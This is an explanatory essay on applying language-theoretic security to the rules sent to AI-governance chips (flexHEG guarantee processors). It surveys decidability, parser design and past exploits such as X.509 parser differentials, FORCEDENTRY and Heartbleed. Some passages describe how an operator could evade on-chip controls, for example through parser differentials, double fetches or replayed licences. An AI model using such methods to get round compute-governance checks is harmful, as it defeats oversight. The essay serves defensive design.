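# Language-theoretic security and non-Turing-complete policy formats for governing AI chips

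## Rules sent to AI chips and the terms needed to discuss them

Hardware-enabled governance is the idea of building enforcement of artificial intelligence (AI) rules into the chips that run AI. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised processors called accelerators, which only a handful of firms can make. A government that wants to know how large a training run was, or to stop one above an agreed size, could therefore rely on the chips instead of the developer's word. Under some proposals, the authorities could also change the rules after the chips leave the factory by sending new ones to a small security processor beside the accelerator.

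Somebody then has to choose a form for those rules. They could be ordinary programs, entries in a fixed table, or statements in a small language whose consequences a reviewer can work out completely. Language-theoretic security (LangSec), a school of computer security that studies how attackers use crafted inputs to take over programs, favours the least powerful form that can express the rules needed.

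The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, conceived by the computer scientist David "davidad" Dalrymple. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two added components. The first, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the instructions and data passing in both directions. It can sign statements about what the chip has done, such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train", and its owners can also configure it to block work that breaks a rule. The second is a secure enclosure around both chips. If someone tries to open it, sensors trigger the erasure of the secret keys inside and, in stricter versions, blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip.

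A policy, or ruleset, is the updatable data or code that determines what the guarantee processor allows. The policy engine is the code on the chip that reads a policy and returns allow or deny. It applies the policy to facts, which are values it takes as true, such as an operation count, a clock reading or a verified signature. A policy might allow a training run to exceed 10^26 operations only with a valid licence. The facts here are the operation count and the result of the licence check.

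Several parties send things to the guarantee processor:

| What arrives | Who produces it | What the guarantee processor does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data for the AI chip | The chip's operator | Inspects it, and may block it |
| A description of the planned computation | The AI developer | Compares it with measurements |
| New firmware or a new policy | Parties holding signing keys | Installs it if enough of them have signed |
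| A time-limited licence | An authority such as a regulator | Keeps the AI chip running until the licence expires |
| Operation counts and encryption keys | Guarantee processors on other chips | Merges the counts into its own log and decrypts traffic |

The licence exists because an operator can decline an unwelcome update. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering volume of the same series, proposes that each licence carry a minimum software version, so that a chip with an outdated policy stops working when its current licence runs out. How quickly a new rule takes effect depends on how often licences expire, and Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example. In the conference talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) wanted new rulesets to arrive perhaps every ten minutes, so that authorities could respond to an AI emergency.

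All of these messages, whoever writes them, reach the guarantee processor over equipment that the operator controls, and the operator may be the party the rules are meant to bind. Signatures stop the operator from forging an update, but they don't protect a badly built update parser, because the parser has to read at least some of the bytes before it can check a signature.

### Bytes, policy languages and workloads

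In discussions of rules for AI chips, it is easy to confuse three things: the bytes in which a policy is sent, the range of computations its language can express, and the AI workload the policy is used to evaluate.

The byte format determines which strings are well-formed policies, but very little about what a policy can compute. A file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, can hold a short list of limits or a complete Python program stored as one long string. The same rule can also be written in more than one format. For example, *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI software inside companies, has a policy language with JSON and YAML forms that have the same meaning.

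The computing power of a policy language determines what a policy can do after the engine has read its bytes. A policy may only be able to look up a value, or it may also be able to combine conditions, repeat steps, or run without limit. This power is separate from the strictness of the byte format, so an authority can pair a strict format with an unrestricted language, or a loose format with a very limited one. A loose format exposes the parser to attack, and an unrestricted language leaves reviewers unsure what even a well-formed policy will do.

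The workload is the AI computation that a policy evaluates, such as a training run on 10,000 chips. Restricting the policy language does not restrict the workload. For example, a policy that compares an operation count with a limit works the same way for a simple image classifier as for very complex training code, because the policy reads only the count. The count must be right, however, and producing a trustworthy count may be much harder than comparing it with a limit.

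### Turing-completeness, decidability and Rice's theorem

A language is Turing-complete if it can express any computation, given enough time and memory. Python is Turing-complete, and so is a tiny language with whole-number variables, addition, subtraction and an unrestricted "while" loop. A table that lists chip models and the largest cluster each may join is not Turing-complete, because it only supports lookups.

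A yes-or-no question is decidable if some algorithm always answers it correctly in finite time. For example, the question "Does this table let any model join a cluster of more than 512 chips?" is decidable because an algorithm can read every row and answer yes if any row has a number above 512, and no otherwise.

The halting problem is the question whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. These two lines stop if n starts at 6 and run for ever if n starts at 7:

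```
while n != 0:
    n = n - 2
```

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or loop forever. If such an algorithm existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own text and then does the opposite of the prediction, looping if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The prediction would be wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist.

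Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to program behaviour in general. No algorithm can decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all such programs have the property or none do. For example, no checker can determine for every policy written in such a language whether it will ever let an unlicensed chip run. For any program P, one can write the policy "run P; when P finishes, allow everything". That policy lets an unlicensed chip run exactly when P halts, so a checker that worked for every policy would also solve the halting problem.

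*The Two Boundaries* (2026), a paper on governing AI software, states that Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties of Turing-complete programs, meaning properties of their behaviour rather than their text. Whether a policy file is shorter than four kilobytes is a property of its text, and any computer can check it. The theorem no longer applies if the policy language is less powerful than a Turing-complete one, though some questions about behaviour can remain undecidable.

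Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but a real guarantee processor has finite memory, so in principle an algorithm could settle any question about it by going through all its possible states. This is impractical, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states. More importantly, the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. Dalrymple points to HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. An authority could likewise write one policy in a general-purpose language and attach a proof that it behaves as intended. But it could not have a routine check that also works on every later policy, including those whose authors made no effort to make them easy to verify.

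The flexHEG literature raises these limits in relation to workloads. Petrie and Aarne mention the halting problem and Rice's theorem when discussing how to analyse an AI program before it runs, and they are unsure how much the limits matter in practice. They avoid the limits by logging the operations the chip actually performs and judging the log, which is a finite record of past events. This does not work for a policy that people have to approve before it takes effect, because they want to know how it will handle every request it will ever face.

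### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a system is all the code and hardware whose failure would break the system's guarantee. In a flexHEG device, it includes the enclosure and its sensors, the clock, the guarantee processor, the code that checks signatures, and the policy engine. A fault in a single instruction can be enough to break the guarantee. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack on ordinary chips in which an attacker disturbs the supply voltage at the moment the chip checks a firmware signature. On an unprotected device, the check then passes and the chip loads unapproved software.

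What belongs to the trusted computing base depends on the design. If the guarantee processor relies on what the accelerator reports about itself, the trusted computing base includes the accelerator and its secret design. Petrie and Aarne prefer an "interlock", which places the guarantee processor on the path that all data must take. The processor can then treat the accelerator as a black box and recompute random samples of its results.

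The policy's format also affects how much reviewers have to trust. A wrong rule breaks the guarantee in any format, but a policy written as a table can at worst return allow where it should return deny. If the policy is a program running with the full privileges of the guarantee processor, a bug or malicious code in it can also leak keys or rewrite the update mechanism, and every new policy adds code that reviewers have to trust.

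### General-purpose logic against least power

Petrie and Aarne give 25 design goals for flexHEG. The first, "Can execute general-purpose logic", is meant to let the device support many kinds of guarantee. This goal goes back to an earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), which calls for "general-purpose computation" on the compliance processor so that decision-makers keep as much freedom as possible without new hardware. LangSec advice is instead to use the least computational power that suffices.

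The case for generality is serious. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development after a manufacturer starts work. Nobody can list today the rules that governments will want by then. Some of the checks also need heavy computation, which a lookup table cannot do. They would like the guarantee processor to manage about 1/192 of the work of a Blackwell chip (an Nvidia accelerator), enough to double-check one of its 192 main processing units. They also suggest that a language model running locally could search logs for disguised training runs.

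But the same list of goals also calls for a system free of hidden surveillance or control, whose integrity third parties can verify. Suppose a state must decide whether to accept a new policy from a rival, and wants to know whether any combination of inputs would shut down its data centres. If the policy can be arbitrary code, Rice's theorem implies that no general procedure can answer that question. Petrie and colleagues encounter this problem in an appendix about Dalrymple's original idea that rulesets should limit what later rulesets can do. They write that this would require a formal language for describing rules, general enough to be flexible and simple enough for people to reason about what counts as a backdoor or a kill switch. They judge it most likely infeasible in early versions.

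Separating measurement from decisions would remove part of the conflict. General-purpose code could count operations and inspect logs, and it would change rarely, after slow review. Rules in a small restricted language could then combine the results into a decision to allow or deny, and these rules could change often. Petrie and Aarne come close to this when they suggest that replacing the whole system might need a supermajority of signers, while changing numbers in a parameter file, within a set range, might need fewer. A parameter file is about the least expressive policy format possible and firmware is the most expressive, and they propose nothing in between. A drawback of the split is that a rule that depends on a new kind of measurement would still have to wait for new firmware.

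### No published design specifies a policy language

As of late 2026, no published chip-governance design appears to specify the language in which its policies are written. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode for counting signatures on an update, but the update itself is a firmware binary. They plan about 20 person-years of work on a language and its checking system, but that language would describe workloads, not policies. They want it to be flexible enough for users' needs but not so flexible that analysing the logs becomes intractable. A policy language would face the same tradeoff between flexibility and ease of analysis. Dalrymple compares the update mechanism to a smart contract (a program that a blockchain runs automatically), but the comparison concerns how signers replace rules, and he names no notation for the rules themselves.

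Other designs avoid the question by making the policy very small. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), thousands of security blocks spread across a chip each need fresh authorisation to keep working, so the rule amounts to an allowance that runs down. *Resourced Authority* (2026) combines a signed compute licence with a hardware maximum that no licence can exceed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Its categories include on-chip verification, kill-switches, caps on operation rates and offline licensing, but none covers the form of the rules. Designers of governance software for companies have gone further on the form of rules, as the UPA language shows, but they don't have to protect a company's own servers against a hostile owner with physical access.

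### From idea to product

Engineers often rate maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, where 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a system proven in use. The 2024 memo placed the parts of flexHEG between levels 2 and 6 and gave the end of 2025 as the hoped-for date for convincing prototypes. By April 2025 there was one prototype, which took high-resolution power measurements. A guarantee processor could use these measurements as input, but the prototype was far from the whole device. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to bring the technology to level 5 or 6.

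In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 governance mechanisms from the published literature. FlexHEG-based claims, on-chip counting of operations and hardware off-switches were all rated at levels 2 to 3, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototypes. Schemes that require several governments to approve a training run were rated at level 1. The ratings are based on public documents, so they would not reflect unpublished work at chipmakers.

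Some of the groundwork exists in products. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 accelerator has secret keys set at manufacture, a start-up process that checks firmware signatures, and counters for the operations it performs, although the counters are meant for debugging and firmware can access them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that makers of commercial accelerators leave physical attacks out of their threat models, but a flexHEG device would have to withstand those attacks.

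The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defence bill in mid-November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Act's strictest option would have a chip signal its location. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia staff had told him, though never in writing, that they could do this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the definition in the version that a House committee passed in March. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. Any one of these may be enough, so a regulator could apply the law without sending a rule to a chip.

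## The LangSec argument: treating every input as a formal language

LangSec advice on the rules sent to a chip would be the same as for any other input: make the format as simple as the job allows, and check each message completely before other code uses it. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, set out the argument for this advice in December 2011. They wanted to explain why some protocols keep producing security holes however carefully programmers patch them. Their reasoning has five steps:

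1. The valid inputs to a program form a language in the mathematical sense.
2. The code that handles inputs acts as a recognizer for a language, and that should be the language of valid inputs.
3. Some languages have no recognizer that always gives an answer.
4. An algorithm can check whether any two recognizers accept the same inputs only in the simpler classes of language.
5. Computing power is therefore a privilege, and designers should give inputs as little of it as possible.

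### Languages and recognizers

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. For messages sent to a chip, the alphabet is the 256 possible byte values. If a licence message consists of an 8-byte chip number followed by a 4-byte expiry date, its language is the set of all 2^96 possible 12-byte strings. A grammar, a finite list of rules for building strings, can describe a language far too large to list.

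A recognizer accepts every string in a language and rejects all others. Every program that reads messages accepts some set of strings, even if its author never wrote down what that set should be. Attackers look for strings that the program accepts but its author did not expect. For example, if the licence reader also accepts a 13-byte message and copies it into a 12-byte space, the last byte overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

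The LangSec mission statement recommends that programmers keep recognition in a separate piece of code, which rejects bad messages and turns good ones into structured data, such as a record with a chip number and a date. The rest of the program works only with that data. LangSec researchers use the name "shotgun parser" for a program that scatters its checks through the processing code. Such a program may act on the first half of a message before finding a fault in the second.

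Validity can depend on more than the bytes, however. A licence that was valid in March may have expired by June, even though it is still well formed. Sassaman and colleagues allow for this by separating whether a message fits the grammar from whether it causes a permitted change in the program's state. Language theory is most useful for the grammar check, and ordinary program logic has to handle the rest.

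### The Chomsky hierarchy

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky began to rank classes of grammars by the complexity of the languages they can generate. Each class corresponds to a kind of abstract machine, or automaton, that can recognise its languages. LangSec uses this ranking to measure how complex an input format is.

| Class of language | Machine that recognises it | Example | Does some recognizer always answer? | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars describe the same language? |
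|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite-state machine | Packets of fixed length in ATM, a networking standard | Yes | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Pushdown automaton (a finite-state machine with a stack) that never has to guess | JSON | Yes | Yes, but at a possibly enormous cost |
| Context-free | Pushdown automaton that may guess | Strings that read the same backwards, with no marker in the middle | Yes | No |
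| Context-sensitive | Linear-bounded automaton, whose memory is proportional to the length of the input | A decimal number of any size, followed by that many bytes | Yes | No |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine, with unlimited memory | Fonts whose built-in program eventually stops | Not for every language | No |

The classes are nested, so every regular language is also context-free, and so on down the table. A finite-state machine can check that a message has 12 bytes, but it cannot check that brackets match if they can be nested to any depth. A machine with a stack can, by adding an item for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. It can also recognize a string that reads the same backwards by storing the first half on the stack and comparing it with the second half, but it has to guess where the second half begins.

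The 2011 article's summary of the hierarchy describes Turing-recognizable (recursively enumerable) languages as undecidable, but only some of them are, since the class also contains all the simpler languages. Context-sensitive languages are decidable, though the summary could leave a reader thinking otherwise. As *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) explains, the rules of their grammars never shorten a string, so a recognizer never needs to store anything longer than its input. A machine with limited memory has a limited number of configurations. If it runs for more steps than that, it must be in a loop, and the recognizer can stop and reject the input. This can take impractically long, but it always gives an answer.

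The article also wrongly equates unambiguous grammars, in which each string has only one derivation, with deterministic ones. The grammar for even-length palindromes is unambiguous because it builds each string from the middle outwards in only one way, yet no deterministic pushdown automaton can recognise these strings. Makarov (2022), in *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved*, notes that most unambiguous grammars are not deterministic. *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free Grammars* (2023) reports that it is still an open problem whether an algorithm can decide if any two unambiguous grammars are equivalent, but the article lists equivalence as undecidable for every class beyond the deterministic one.

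A more important problem is that the article confuses the form of an input with its behaviour. Sassaman and colleagues write that SQL, the database query language, became Turing-complete when it gained recursive queries, and that this makes validating it hopeless. But in a longer report from the same year, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), the group notes that three widely used databases parse SQL with deterministic context-free grammars. A computer can always tell whether a query is well-formed SQL, even though it cannot always tell what the query will do.

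Undecidability causes trouble when the definition of a valid input includes a condition on behaviour, such as "this font's program stops" or "this policy never blocks a licensed chip". *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) treats how much an input can do as a separate problem from how complex its syntax is, though a related one. Its example is Ethereum, a blockchain whose contracts are Turing-complete programs. Ethereum charges a fee for each operation, which limits how long a contract can run but not what it can do. The fee did not prevent a large theft in 2016 from The DAO, an investment fund run by such a contract.

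### Parser differentials

Two programs that exchange messages need to interpret them the same way. A parser differential occurs when two programs interpret the same bytes differently. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that systems with several components should use message formats simple enough for an algorithm to check that the components' parsers are equivalent.

This check gets much harder for more expressive classes of language. For deterministic finite-state machines, a fast algorithm has existed since 1971 (*Simple grammar bisimilarity, with an application to session type equivalence*, 2024). For deterministic context-free languages, Géraud Sénizergues proved in a 159-page paper around 2000 that an algorithm exists. *Equivalence of pushdown automata via first-order grammars* (2018) describes the problem's complexity as far from clear. The best known upper bound grows like a tower of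 exponents (2^2^2...) whose height increases with the size of the input. Containment, or whether one recognizer accepts everything another accepts, is undecidable even for deterministic pushdown automata (*Unary Pushdown Automata and Straight-Line Programs*, 2014).

LangSec researchers recommend staying within deterministic context-free languages, but comparing parsers automatically is practical only for simpler languages, close to the regular ones. Momot and colleagues concede that developers can hardly use Sénizergues's method to verify their software. They advise generating every parser from one grammar, which reduces the need to compare parsers afterwards.

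The best-known parser differentials involve X.509, the format of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A website owner sends a request to a certificate authority, a company that browsers trust. The authority checks that the applicant controls the site named in the request's Common Name field, and then signs a certificate. Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson (2009), in *PKI Layer Cake*, found that a request could contain several Common Names and that different software would read different ones. Suppose an attacker lists their own site, then bank A, then bank B, then a wildcard that matches any site:

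| Software | Which names it reads | Sites it accepts the certificate for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, a library that an authority might use to check requests | The first | The attacker's own site |
| Internet Explorer | All, but it rejects very broad wildcards | The attacker's site, bank A and bank B |
| Firefox | The last | Every site |

After confirming that the attacker owns the first site, the certificate authority signs the certificate. Firefox users can then connect to a fake version of any website without a warning.

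A zero byte inside a name had a similar effect. An attacker could request a certificate for a name made of the bank's address, a zero byte and the attacker's own domain. The authority's software read the whole name and checked who owned the domain at the end, but Internet Explorer and Firefox stopped reading at the zero byte and accepted the certificate for the bank. Kaminsky and colleagues also found an overflow bug in Internet Explorer. The number that marks a field as a Common Name ends in 3. If a request replaced that 3 with 2^64 + 3, the value overflowed in the browser and became 3 again. The authority's software did not recognise the number and ignored the field, while the browser read the field as the site's name.

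Sassaman and colleagues blame the complexity of the underlying format, which led programmers to write parsers by hand. That explains some of the errors. But all three programs could accept the same certificate and still identify different owners, so checking that they accept the same strings would not have exposed the problem. The programs also have to extract the same data from each string. Even JSON, a format that LangSec researchers recommend, can have the same problem, because some JSON parsers keep the first value when a key appears twice and others keep the last.

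Parser differentials matter for AI chips because several pieces of code may handle one message. Android phones had such a flaw, known as Master Key. A Java program checked the signature on an app package and a C++ program installed it, but the two parsed the package differently, so an attacker could install unsigned software. The eventual fix included using the same parser for both steps. A guarantee processor that checks an update's signature with one parser and loads the policy with another could have the same weakness.

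An operator might disguise forbidden work by finding instructions that an accelerator interprets differently from the guarantee processor that inspects them. The nearest precedent is in network monitoring, where Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed in 1998 that attackers could craft traffic that a monitoring device would reassemble in one way and the computer it protected in another.

### Weird machines and FORCEDENTRY

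Sassaman and colleagues sum up their advice on computing power as "Starve the Turing Beast". They reason that an attack delivered through crafted input works like a program. The input drives the target into states its designers did not foresee, and these states and the transitions between them form a weird machine that the attacker can program. If the format already offers loops or arithmetic, the attacker has less to build. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* later formally defined weird machines.

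FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones by the spyware company NSO Group, is an extreme case. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero security team, analysed a sample that had targeted a Saudi activist. The victim did not have to click on anything. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The attacker sent a file with a .gif name through iMessage. Apple's image library ignored the name and worked out the format from the contents, which exposed more than 20 image decoders to any sender. The file was actually a PDF containing an image in JBIG2, an old format for compressing scanned text.
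2. The JBIG2 decoder added up the number of symbols in the image, using a 32-bit counter. The attacker made the total exceed 2^32, so the counter wrapped round to a small number and the decoder set aside too little memory. As it copied in the list of symbols, it overwrote data beyond the end of that space.
3. The overwritten data included the recorded height of the page being drawn, which became enormous. The decoder relied on the height to keep drawing commands inside the page, so the commands could now read and change other memory.
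4. JBIG2 has commands that refine an image by combining bits with the logical operations AND, OR, XOR and XNOR. The attacker used them as the parts of a circuit.

These operations are enough to build any logic circuit. For bits a and b, the expression (a AND b) XOR 1 gives NAND ("not both"), and NAND gates can be combined to make every other logic gate. The attackers used over 70,000 commands to make a small computer, with registers and a 64-bit adder, inside the image decoder. This computer ran the first stage of the attack on the iPhone's next layer of defence. Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September 2021 and later stopped decoding GIF files in the exposed part of the system.

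The case supports the LangSec view that unneeded power in a language is dangerous, since the attackers used JBIG2's logical operations, meant for compression, as logic gates. It also shows the limits of restricting a language. JBIG2 has no loops, and the decoder goes through the commands once, so decoding an ordinary file always finishes. A memory error let the attackers build a computer anyway. Momot and colleagues make a similar point about a 2011 flaw in TrueType fonts. These fonts contain a Turing-complete language, but the attack needed no more than a linear-bounded automaton. Guaranteeing that every policy will stop therefore does not protect a chip if the engine that reads the policy has memory errors.

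Reducing the number of formats helps, but each remaining parser still has to be correct. *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (Beer, 2025) describes how NSO used another flaw in the same image library before Apple fixed it in September 2023.

Designers can often restrict a format without replacing it. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* describes Dejector, a 2005 tool that protects databases from malicious queries. Dejector takes the database's grammar and a set of queries the application is meant to send, keeps only the grammar rules those queries use, and generates a recognizer for the smaller language. An authority that adopted an existing policy language could likewise accept only the part it needed.

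### The case against Postel's law

Jon Postel, who edited many of the Internet's early standards, advised programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others". This advice, now called Postel's law, helped software from many authors work together. Sassaman and colleagues argue that it also made software less secure, because tolerant programs may repair the same faulty message in different ways and so create parser differentials.

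Tolerance can also be dangerous in a single program. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, involved a message that asks a server to send back some data and states its length. Attackers sent less data than they stated. OpenSSL should have rejected these messages, but it copied the stated number of bytes and so sent back whatever was next in its memory. Momot and colleagues want programs to be definite instead of liberal about what they accept. If a program has to support a faulty sender, they would rather change the specification to formally include the faulty messages.

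Strictness should cause fewer problems for AI chips than it did for the early Internet, because one authority could define the format and write most of the messages. The risk is that if a chip's recognizer rejects a valid licence by mistake, the chip will stop when its current licence expires.

### Seven common errors and how many bugs they explain

Momot and colleagues sort the mistakes that LangSec aims to prevent into seven types:

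| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing: checks mixed into the processing code | The web framework Rails did not filter dots in file paths, so attackers could reach files outside the intended folder |
| Input code more powerful than the format needs | The search engine Elasticsearch accepted queries written in a general-purpose programming language, and attackers used them to run their own code |
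| A language more complex than deterministic context-free | Images could tell Adobe Reader to move its drawing position, and it wrote pixels outside the memory set aside for them |
| Different programs interpret the input differently | Android Master Key |
| An incomplete specification | A description of an old SSL encryption method did not make clear when part of a key could be sent unencrypted |
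| One field with two purposes | In the clock-synchronisation protocol NTP, a field for choosing a key could also mean that no authentication was needed |
| Processing invalid input instead of rejecting it | Heartbleed |

They then examined all 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received an official identifier between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that avoiding these errors would have prevented 35 of them, or about 74%. Shotgun parsing best explained 13, and accepting invalid input best explained 11. The 12 that would have remained mostly involved cryptography or the timing of parallel operations.

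The estimate has clear weaknesses. The people who devised the categories also judged the bugs, after the fact and without rewriting OpenSSL to see which bugs would have disappeared. LangSec's website describes a more direct test. Members of the group wrote a parser for DNP3, a complex protocol for controlling industrial equipment, and report that it withstood fuzzing (automated testing with large numbers of malformed inputs) where other parsers did not. This evidence also comes from the method's advocates, and the parsers may have differed in other ways, such as the skill of their programmers. A controlled comparison, in which similar teams wrote the same parser with and without the method, would be stronger evidence.

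The survey supports LangSec's advice on checking input much more than its advice on limiting language complexity. Momot and colleagues attributed none of the 47 bugs to a language more complex than deterministic context-free. The benefit they estimate comes from writing down the format, checking the whole message before processing it and rejecting anything invalid.

Serious bugs occur even in parsers for simple formats. Nginx, a popular web server, reads web requests with a hand-written finite-state machine, the least powerful kind of parser. Its code for reading the length of a chunk of data had an integer overflow that went unnoticed for years, although programmers had understood a very similar bug in another web server since 2002. Momot and colleagues attribute this to code that nobody could follow, with 57 branching statements and 272 single-character cases. They recommend generating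 the parser from a grammar or writing code that closely follows one.

*Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting* (2026) describes a tool that infers a context-free grammar by watching which inputs a parser accepts. Running it on the Python version of Liquid, a web template language, exposed a flaw that let attackers exhaust the parser's resources. Fuzzing with the inferred grammar then found five more bugs. Some of these came from deeply nested brackets, which a grammar without a depth limit allows. A format for a small security processor therefore needs explicit limits on nesting and length as well as a simple grammar.

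### Finite inputs, length fields and checksums

Real messages have a maximum length, so every real format is a finite language and therefore regular. Momot and colleagues argue that the hierarchy still matters in practice, because a limit makes the questions decidable in theory but often still impractical to answer. The same argument applies to a guarantee processor's finite memory.

In practice, the classes often differ in the size of the machine they require. To match two kinds of brackets nested up to 16 deep, a finite-state machine needs 131,071 states, one for each possible arrangement of open brackets. A pushdown automaton needs only a 16-bit stack. Limiting string length can also make hard comparisons between grammars manageable. *Cocke-Younger-Kasami-Schwartz-Zippel algorithm and relatives* (Makarov, 2022) gives an efficient algorithm for checking whether two unambiguous grammars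 agree on all strings of a given length, although the general problem was unsolved at the time.

Length fields don't fit neatly into the Chomsky hierarchy. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* classifies a format as at least context-sensitive if one part of a message determines the structure of another, and it includes most network protocols in this class. This is correct for lengths with no upper limit. But a one-byte length field has only 256 possible values, so a regular grammar can list every case. A four-byte field has more than four billion, too many to list in practice, although a program can handle them with a simple counter. The paper also presents a proof that PKCS#1, a format that pads digital signatures to the length of the signing key, is context-sensitive, but the proof fails because each key length allows only a finite number of valid strings.

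A format's position in the Chomsky hierarchy is therefore a poor guide to the danger of length fields, which played a part in Heartbleed and the Nginx bug. That danger depends on whether the program checks the stated length against the data it received, and whether its arithmetic can overflow.

Checksums and signatures are even less suited to grammars. Momot and colleagues advise against expressing them as grammar rules, which would make the parser more complex for little gain. Instead, the grammar should specify where the checksum or signature is so a parser can find it reliably, and separate code should then verify it. This weakens the idea that one recognizer can fully validate a message, since a signed policy must pass at least two checks in a fixed order.

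### Well-formed but harmful inputs

A recognizer checks that a message has the right form, but a correctly formed message can still do harm. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) collects 75 security incidents from 2014 to 2025 in which an input passed working checks on its format, protocol or signature and still led to an attack. In the SolarWinds attack, for example, malicious software updates had valid signatures because the attackers had tampered with the build process before the company signed the software. In Log4Shell, logging software treated correctly formed text as an instruction.

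Kim and colleagues chose these 75 incidents because they fit the pattern, and they left out six others because the checks were missing or broken. The sample therefore does not show how common such attacks are compared with parser bugs.

Sassaman and colleagues write that a provably correct parser would leave attackers much less to work with but would not make a system unexploitable. On an AI chip, for instance, a recognizer should accept a policy with the single rule "allow everything", because the policy can be well formed and carry a valid signature. To find out that it is dangerous, someone has to work out what it permits, and how hard that is depends on the policy language.

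## Strict recognizers and policies stored as fixed tables

The easiest policy to review is a table with a fixed number of rows, because a reviewer can see what it allows by reading every row. A guarantee processor still needs a recognizer for the file that carries the table, because a bug in the parser could let the operator take over the chip before any row takes effect.

Take an invented policy file that always has 137 bytes:

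| Bytes | Contents | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Format number | Must be 1 |
| 4–7 | Policy version | Any number |
| 8 | Number of rows in use | 0 to 8 |
| 9–72 | Eight rows of 8 bytes | Unused rows contain only zeros |
| 73–136 | Signature over bytes 0–72 | Must match the authority's key |

### Rules for the recognizer

Every program that reads the file should use a parser generated from the same grammar, which avoids parser differentials like Android's Master Key flaw. The grammar may also have to be stricter than an existing standard. Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues report in *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (2017) that before writing their parser for the industrial protocol DNP3, they had to define its syntax more precisely than the standard did. They recommend the most restrictive definition that serves the program's purpose.

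Each policy should have only one valid encoding. CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON, lets a program write the number 5 as one byte (05), two bytes (18 05) or three bytes (19 00 05). Deterministic CBOR, a stricter version, allows only the shortest. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic Applied to CBOR, CDDL, and COSE* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) gave the first proof that deterministic CBOR is non-malleable, meaning that two different byte strings never represent the same value.

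Extra encodings are dangerous when a system identifies messages by their hash, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes. Suppose a chip prevents operators from reusing a one-time licence by storing the hash of each licence file it has accepted. The signature cannot cover its own bytes, so if the chip accepts two encodings of the signature field, an operator can switch between them without the signing key. This changes the file's hash, so the chip accepts the same licence twice. A single encoding also helps when several governments must approve a policy, since each can encode the agreed text on its own computer and check that the hashes match.

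Every length needs an upper limit, and the recognizer must compare each stated length with the data that arrived. Bratus and colleagues trace Heartbleed to two nested lengths that OpenSSL never compared. In a 2002 flaw in the remote-login program OpenSSH, the lengths of a message's options added up to more than an integer could hold, so the program set aside too little memory. Short inputs can also expand during parsing. In the "billion laughs" attack, a small XML file defines one piece of text as several copies of another, which is itself several copies of a third, and so on until the parser has filled gigabytes of memory. The invented policy file avoids these problems because every field has a fixed position and size. For formats that need nesting, Ramananandro and colleagues show how to check certain nested structures with a constant amount of stack memory, so an attacker cannot exhaust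 the stack with deep nesting.

The chip should check that the whole file is valid before it uses any field. XML parsers often break this rule, because an XML document can make the parser fetch another file partway through reading. Attackers have used this feature to steal files. Bratus and colleagues counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML, 216 of which involved this feature, and 96 related to JSON, which lacks it. The comparison is rough because it does not adjust for how widely or how long each format was used.

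The bytes must also stay the same between the check and the use. If the policy file sits in memory that the operator's computer can write to, the chip might read a row count of 8 and approve it. The operator could then change the count to 200 before the chip reads it again to load the rows. The chip can prevent this problem, called a double fetch, by copying the file into private memory before checking it, or by reading each byte only once.

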